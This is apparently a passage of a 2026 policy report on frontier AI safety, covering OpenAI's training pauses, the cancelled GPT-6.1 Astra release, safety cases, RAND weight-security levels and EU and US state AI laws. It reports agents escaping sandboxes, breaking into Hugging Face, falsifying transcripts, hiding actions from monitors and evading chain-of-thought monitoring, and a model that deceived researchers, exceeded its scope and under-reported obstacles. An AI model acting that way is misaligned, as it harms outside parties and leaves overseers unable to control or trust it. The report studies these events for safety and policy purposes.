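In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers made up at most 3.5% of the total. Making misconduct uncommon isn't enough to make such an operation safe, because a small minority of agents that can communicate can still do damage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That total doesn't show how many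 of these cases were break-ins.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first steps were narrow and quick. It stopped ExploitGym and suspended any run on its research clusters where a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly soon. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still in use.

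The broader pause came in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI did not give the pause's start and end dates. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

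OpenAI paused training only partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework, which it was rewriting. OpenAI needed to rebuild its research environment during the pause anyway, so it is hard to tell how much training it gave up purely out of caution.

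Some of the changes from August are more lasting than the pause. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation and reinforcement learning run that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

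In August, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to a post it published on 31 August. Unlike OpenAI's pause that month, these measures applied to particular kinds of testing and training and, as far as is known, did not affect Anthropic's main models.

On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Russian outlet The Insider (2026) also reports that it had emerged shortly before that agents collecting data from US government websites were going beyond their tasks.

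OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending the 11-day September pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages instead.

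| | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's August pause** | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment |
| **OpenAI's largest planned run** | On hold until 28 August | That run only |
| **Anthropic's August halt** | Several weeks for the training environments | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
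| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | Cancelled in late September; successor released 17 November | A release planned for October |

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents still escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This modest claim leaves room for routes that are difficult to exploit or easy to detect.

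Outsiders have not confirmed the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

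### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the new model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation for the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

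This is the best example from 2026 of OpenAI holding back a model because of how it behaved in tests. Nobody has reported that GPT-6.1 Astra harmed anyone outside the company. The tests served the purpose developers say they have, and OpenAI accepted a result it did not like.

The delay was short, though. The cancelled model would have come out in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved model. GPT-6.2 Astra had also not fully fixed the problem. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is similar to one of OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. The new model may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show whether it is.

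GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI has relied on since the summer to catch what its sandboxes miss. Mowshowitz accepts that the monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when given both a model's reasoning and its actions, but he expects them to become less useful where they matter most.

### Amodei's essay and the proposal for safety cases

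On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and pledged to match that commitment.

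Neither man promised to slow down alone. The steps that would directly limit the speed of development depend on agreement from competitors or governments, so the essay is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause. The essay did change what the two companies were willing to say in public, but a new incident, not the essay, led to OpenAI's second training pause eight days later.

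OpenAI's next proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of an activity. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

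A safety case reverses the burden of proof in an if-then commitment. Under Anthropic's old policy, inconclusive tests left the company's obligations unclear. With a safety case, a developer that can't make a convincing argument from the evidence should not proceed. Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 proposal was similar, but it left that judgement to regulators.

The detailed guidelines are based closely on the July failure. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends checking training data for faulty tasks, penalising models that exploit the test environment and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. It also says that monitors should be able to alert staff and pause a run automatically, and that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further work. The guidelines could easily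 miss a different kind of failure, and OpenAI concedes that future incidents may not resemble the one at Hugging Face.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Most of the people who assess a safety case therefore work for the company that wants to continue.

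OpenAI has since proposed that every developer be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal did not set the first threshold or specify how a developer would pass the safety check.

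### Whether companies stop before harm

In 2026, OpenAI showed that a frontier developer will interrupt training without a binding promise to do so. It paused training twice in about two months, diverted part of its computing power to monitoring and cancelled a release. It described great cost and delays to its research, but published no figure. By November it claimed that its new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, so the pauses did not visibly push it out of the leading group.

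This weakens one part of Karnofsky's case against unilateral pauses, his argument that rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. A pause of 11 days or two weeks gave OpenAI's rivals little time to benefit. But the pause Karnofsky had in mind could have lasted for years, and OpenAI's actions in 2026 don't show whether it would accept one that long.

The timing of the pauses supports a less generous interpretation. OpenAI's staff had reasons to stop the tests three times before the attack. They let the work continue in late May and on 27 June, then suspended the cyber tests for about two days on 5 July. OpenAI stopped training its main models only after a break-in at another company. The September pause also followed an escape, though OpenAI says it contained that one.

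OpenAI also decided by itself when to end each pause. It set no public condition in advance that an outsider could check, and when training resumed in October, it took three weeks to announce it. Its August repairs may have prevented worse incidents, but they did not prevent the one in September. The company can reasonably answer that it used each pause to find and fix real weaknesses, but without independent verification, nobody else can judge whether 11 days was long enough.

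On balance, the record suggests that companies stop training after an incident and decide for themselves how long to stop. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI can act on a warning before harm occurs, at least when doing so delays one product by a few weeks. But the cancellation followed two months of intense public attention, so it doesn't show what the company would do with less attention on it.

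One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If it is the last, a company that waits for visible incidents before it stops may not get another in time. METR has called for independent investigations that would go further than its own study of the attack and examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes of the misconduct. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses.

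A promise to pause at a capability threshold would not necessarily have prevented the July attack, because the agents escaped during the test meant to measure their capabilities. A rule for responding to incidents would have been more useful. On 27 June, staff knew that agents in ExploitGym were communicating without permission and probing internal systems. If OpenAI's current 30-minute rule had applied to that alert, staff could not have dismissed it as a false alarm and would have had to pause the test 14 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

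## Protecting model weights from theft: the RAND security levels

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, anyone who had stolen its weights could have gone on training the same model without the company's monitors, in a country where no rule for developers applied. Other safety measures therefore depend partly on whether developers can stop people from copying their weights. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could reportedly keep out most criminals but not the most capable states. Experts disagree about whether defending against those states should come before other safety work.

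### What a thief gains

Stealing a model can save a thief the cost of training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

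Safety training gives little protection once someone has the weights. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) reported that his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. He also expected thieves to be less careful with a very capable model. A developer might use it slowly and under close watch for alignment research, but a government desperate enough to steal it would be more likely to use it to build a stronger model as fast as possible.

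Theft is also harder to undo than unauthorised use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, contractors obtained a key in April that let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This is probably the incident Bloomberg had reported. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could do because the model was still running on machines it controlled.

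### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined each security level as the protection needed against one class.

RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or finding a forgotten copy on a less protected machine. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, breaking into a building, and reading the signals that hardware gives off as it runs. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

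The experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed against an average technology company using each method. In announcing the report, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, while the most capable state would have more than 80%. Probably only state-level attackers can use eight of the 38 methods, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never consider them.

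A company can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another. Suppose an attacker can try nine independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Closing one route completely lowers this only to 57%, but halving the chance of success on each of the nine lowers it to 37%. For this reason, the RAND levels require many kinds of protection at once.

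| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates, limits on who can reach sensitive data |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive operations, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
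| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, audited hardware, four independent layers |
| **SL5** | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

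The extra layers matter because RAND assumes that a strong attacker will get through some of them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each layer, 25% of attempts pass two layers, about 6% pass four and 0.4% pass eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. A trusted employee who can bypass several layers reduces the benefit, so the higher levels also require more checks on staff.

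Limits on outgoing data make use of the size of frontier model weights, which can reach terabytes. If a company caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days, which gives its staff time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely obstruct legitimate use.

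The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company must let no more than a few dozen people access its weights. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, a finding that Anthropic later cited when it gave up its promise to pause.

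RAND's security levels carefully summarise expert opinion rather than tests of which defences stop which attackers. They may also go out of date. RAND's estimates describe attackers in 2024, when mainly states had access to large numbers of unknown software flaws. In 2026 the AI model Mythos Preview found thousands of such flaws. If criminals get models that can do the same, defences that deserved an SL3 rating in 2024 may no longer stop them.

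### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at SL3 or just below it, citing two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Neither company has published an outside assessment that would settle the question.

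Anthropic's description of its security makes the reported rating plausible. In its August risk report, the company said its ASL-3 protections were meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and states that can combine previously unknown flaws into new attacks. It believed no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats in general, so a company that excludes the most capable insiders probably falls short of it.

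AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks companies' safety policies, considers the exclusion of insiders a serious weakness. An outside attacker can often break into an employee's computer and then do whatever that employee could do, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. RAND likewise recommends protection against insiders partly to defend against attackers who pose as them.

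ai.rud.is lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, is not among the ten. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this should be a strategic next step. RAND thought at the time that companies could feasibly adopt it within a year.

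Earlier estimates were similar. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought most were finishing SL2 and becoming solidly SL3, with a few perhaps adding parts of SL4. These are all informal judgements, too imprecise to measure exactly how much security improved, but in none of them were companies close to stopping a determined state from stealing weights.

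There are few public examples of stolen frontier weights. In 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that theft is rare, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish said he expected states had already stolen weights but gave no evidence of a specific theft.

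The incentive to steal model weights is probably growing. Gupta reports that US officials disclosed in late 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software able to break some of the encryption that protects banking and national security information. The National Security Agency warned that foreign powers were already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A stolen model could be worth far more to a government with such an archive than it cost to train.

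### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group that brings together security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the 2024 criticism of AI evaluations with Barnett, helps lead it. In March 2026 the group published a first draft of a standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The online edition, which the group updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026).

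The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses on work that companies have to begin years in advance, so that by 2028 or 2029 developers could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

Preparation takes a long time partly because a company can't easily add the required building features to an existing data centre. The standard adapts the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding highly classified information. The protected areas would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding against radio signals, and double-doored entrances that stop one person following another in. Authorised staff would have to work there in pairs.

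Hardware takes years because chip makers have to design the security features into their products. The standard requires AI chips that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of that protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial security designs generally aren't meant to stop attackers who can physically reach the chip. A developer that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late to influence the next generation of chips.

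Companies may be unable to vet staff well enough on their own. The standard sets out five levels of checks and monitoring, which Thiergart and colleagues call the best feasible private substitute for government security clearances. They leave open whether it is enough against a leading state. Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for the industry, and many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens.

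The whole research network would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would be kept in smaller enclaves where only tested and signed code could run. Many researchers now write and run code interactively, which the enclaves would not allow. They could still experiment quickly in the wider isolated network, but without direct access to the weights.

Each enclave would be in a single building, and anything too large for its restricted connection would have to leave on encrypted physical media. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that training might continue if the sites exchanged updates once a day by physical delivery, but they describe the idea as speculative.

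Nobody has measured how much these rules would slow research. Rosen expects them to slow the development and improvement of models. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict separation of information common in government programmes would have prohibitive costs for AI companies. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said this was not a well-calibrated estimate. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo puts the cost of full-scale secure data centres at tens of billions of dollars.

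It is also unclear how a company could sell access to a model protected at SL5. The draft covers development, training and internal use. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to automating AI research and gets more value from using its models than from selling access to them. Such a lab would have less to lose by disconnecting its best model from the internet. Under SL5, a company that depends on customers using its best model could lose the revenue that pays for the security.

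### The case for putting security first

The argument that weight security is neglected relies on how little companies have promised. Wang and colleagues gave protection of model weights the lowest score in their study, although companies may keep their best defences secret. Nevo, who led the RAND report, points to a version of Google DeepMind's policy that called for only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. AI Lab Watch found that companies planned SL3 or SL4 security even for very powerful systems. Anthropic was the partial exception because it said it would eventually protect its weights from states, but it has since turned that commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

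The long preparation SL5 requires is a stronger reason to act early. A developer can add a classifier or run another evaluation within months, but AI Lab Watch thinks reaching SL5 in less than about two years would be prohibitively expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concludes that on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If the task force finished its preparations at the end of 2028 and a company then needed six months to switch on SL5, the company would reach SL5 in mid-2029, more than a year after OpenAI's target.

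That year could matter because other precautions would be harder to maintain. AI Lab Watch argues that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up research, the developer can't put much effort into safety without falling behind. A developer might otherwise spend several months of its lead studying the model before using it widely. If a less careful rival has the same model, those months may only let the rival get ahead.

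Security can also protect against the models themselves. An isolated network would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against states largely overlap with defences against a model that tries to copy itself out, although their first draft has no controls specific to that danger. Thiergart doesn't believe any system could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and she sees containment as a way to gain time to find a better solution.

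Nevo responds to the concern about cost by proposing to prepare for SL5 now and decide later whether to use it. The government could fund secure chips and prototype buildings without requiring any company to work under SL5 rules until a model needed them. He argues that this preparation would not in itself slow AI progress. It would still use money and skilled engineers that could go to other safety work, but it would avoid most of the daily burden on research until the danger was clearer.

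### Objections and replies

Better defences would force even the most capable states to choose fewer targets, because their attacks are expensive. Every time an attacker uses a previously unknown flaw, the victim may discover and fix it, and finding a replacement can cost millions of dollars. Some people doubt that any company can keep these states out. Ladish accepts that they can break into almost any target, citing China's theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, which the US government had strong reasons to protect.

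Delaying a theft by even some months can be worthwhile, as Karnofsky argued in 2023. The value of the delay depends on how soon the thief could otherwise obtain an equally capable model. If that would take *L* months and stealing one takes *d* months, theft puts the thief *L* − *d* months ahead. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. With that gap, a three-month delay would cut the thief's advantage to between one and four months, and a seven-month delay would remove it.

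Even perfect security would preserve only the lead that the developer already has, and that lead helps only if the developer uses the time well. The lead may be much longer for a model with an ability that no open-weight model is close to matching. Each month may also become more valuable as AI speeds up research, so a short delay could matter more in 2028 than it does now.

Another objection is that companies already have commercial reasons to protect their models, so public money and attention should go to measures they would otherwise neglect. Companies have invested in security. Anthropic's security team, for example, grew from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. But Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and that it falls behind competitors if it alone accepts heavy restrictions.

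Ladish predicted in 2024 that commercial incentives might bring companies to SL3, or in some cases SL4, but not to SL5. Nearly three years later, the two companies in the Financial Times report were at or just below SL3. That is consistent with his prediction, though it could also mean that good security takes a long time to build. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, believes that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. The case for relying on commercial incentives is therefore fairly convincing for protection against criminals but weak for protection against states.

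Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, they collect many of the model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but securing the weights does not prevent it because the rival can be an ordinary customer. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs accused of copying its models. Moonshot made Kimi K3, the open-weight model that completed AISI's simulated network attack, but the accusation does not show how much copying contributed to that ability.

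Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if a rival obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the rival's model then improves on tests of high-risk skills. To make this harder, Anthropic gives users a summary of its model's reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5, it also has a smaller model shorten and reword the comments the main model writes between steps of a task.

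Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on transcripts of real use. The defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic does not yet consider the defences highly robust against someone trying to get around them.

Distillation weakens the case for weight security because a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs, without stealing the weights. But the rival still needs its own capable base model and the computing power to train it, while a thief gets the finished system. Anthropic also expects theft to become relatively more attractive as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more strictly, which could increase the need for weight security.

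A rival may also catch up through its own research. Thiergart replied that security would still matter if China caught up, because each side would have more reason to sabotage the other's models or training data. She feared that when AI is improving itself quickly, a developer might never recover from losing a few weeks. This is a good reason for a government to protect its own country's companies. It is less clear that protecting them reduces catastrophic risk for everyone, since sabotage might also slow down a dangerous project.

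Research secrets are also easier to steal than weights. Thiergart noted that an important one can be a few lines of code, too small for a limit on outgoing data to stop. A Google engineer left the company with more than 500 documents about its chip designs. The SL5 draft therefore covers research secrets as well as weights, but many of its physical barriers work better against someone moving a huge file than against someone who remembers an idea.

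The hardest objection for supporters of strong security to answer is that it does nothing to stop a developer from misusing its own model. It could make such misuse more dangerous by ensuring that nobody else has a comparable system. Ladish thinks SL5 requires heavy government involvement, but he worries about one government gaining a monopoly over such a powerful technology. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the secure data centres and private companies would help run them. Ladish calls for ways to hold the government accountable but does not say what they would be.

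A company that has prepared for SL5 still has to choose to put it into effect. It would face the same pressure that led Anthropic to abandon its promise to pause, because stricter security would slow its work while its competitors continued. AI Lab Watch concludes that strong security needs coordination between companies. But it notes that a company can't easily prove its security level, so each would have reason to suspect its rivals of doing less than they claimed.

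## Safety rules in law: the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

A company that alone adopts strict security or stops training may fall behind its rivals. Lawmakers can reduce that disadvantage by requiring the same precautions of every developer and giving officials the power to check. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed such laws for the most capable models. Legislators based much of the content on companies' voluntary practices, above all publishing a safety framework. There is little evidence yet of what the laws have achieved, partly because New York's and Illinois' do not take effect until January 2027.

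### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. A model falls into the stricter group by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the additional duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse it, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical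 infrastructure from cyberattacks. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not by itself remove these duties. They began on 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market at that time, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out each duty. Independent experts worked out the details in a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

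The Code's safety and security chapter resembles a company's own framework. A developer must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer sets risk levels in advance, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

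The Code requires more outside checking than most company policies do. Independent evaluators must test the model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer must also state which attackers its security is intended to stop, and these must include insiders. That could become a problem for Anthropic, whose stated defences do not cover the most sophisticated insiders.

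A developer must file its first incident report within 2 days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

The Commission had no power to enforce these rules for the first year, until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

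### The three American states

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the European one. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

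California requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and comply with it. The main difference from a voluntary policy is that a company can now face a penalty for breaking its own rules. But California sets no minimum for what a developer must commit to in its framework.

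When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report dangers or violations to the authorities, and the developer may not retaliate against them. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

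New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's definitions and duties. It also creates an oversight office, paid for by the developers, that can write further rules. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

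Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going significantly further than the other two state laws because it requires an annual independent audit. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and can see unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact sensitive parts.

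*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that these audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main safety duties** | Providers of models with systemic risk, by default above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
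| **Outside checks** | Independent evaluators under the Code; the Commission can test models itself | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors | Same as California | Annual independent audit |
| **Incident reports** | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
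| **Start** | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. The text of the laws mostly supports the second view. Their definitions are nearly identical, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit would have little more to do to comply with the California and New York laws.

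### What counts as an incident

All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer must report harm that results when such a risk materialises. It must also report a loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if either causes death or injury. If a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report this when it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

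Under this definition, a company would not have to report the theft of its weights until the theft led to a death or injury. By then the thief might have had the model for months. A California Assembly analysis shows that this was deliberate, since amendments to SB 53 limited certain kinds of incidents to those that result in harm.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably did not qualify on the basis of harm either, because nobody has reported an injury or damage near $1 billion. It might have qualified as deception, since some of the agents falsified their transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to decide that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The European Code fits the case better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

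A deadline would have made little difference in that case, because OpenAI announced its involvement the day after its staff found the evidence, sooner than any of these rules would have required. A duty to report would have been more useful in late May and June, when staff noticed the first warning signs. But those were near misses, which the state laws do not require a developer to report unless they involve deception of the dangerous kind described above.

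### Who audits the developers

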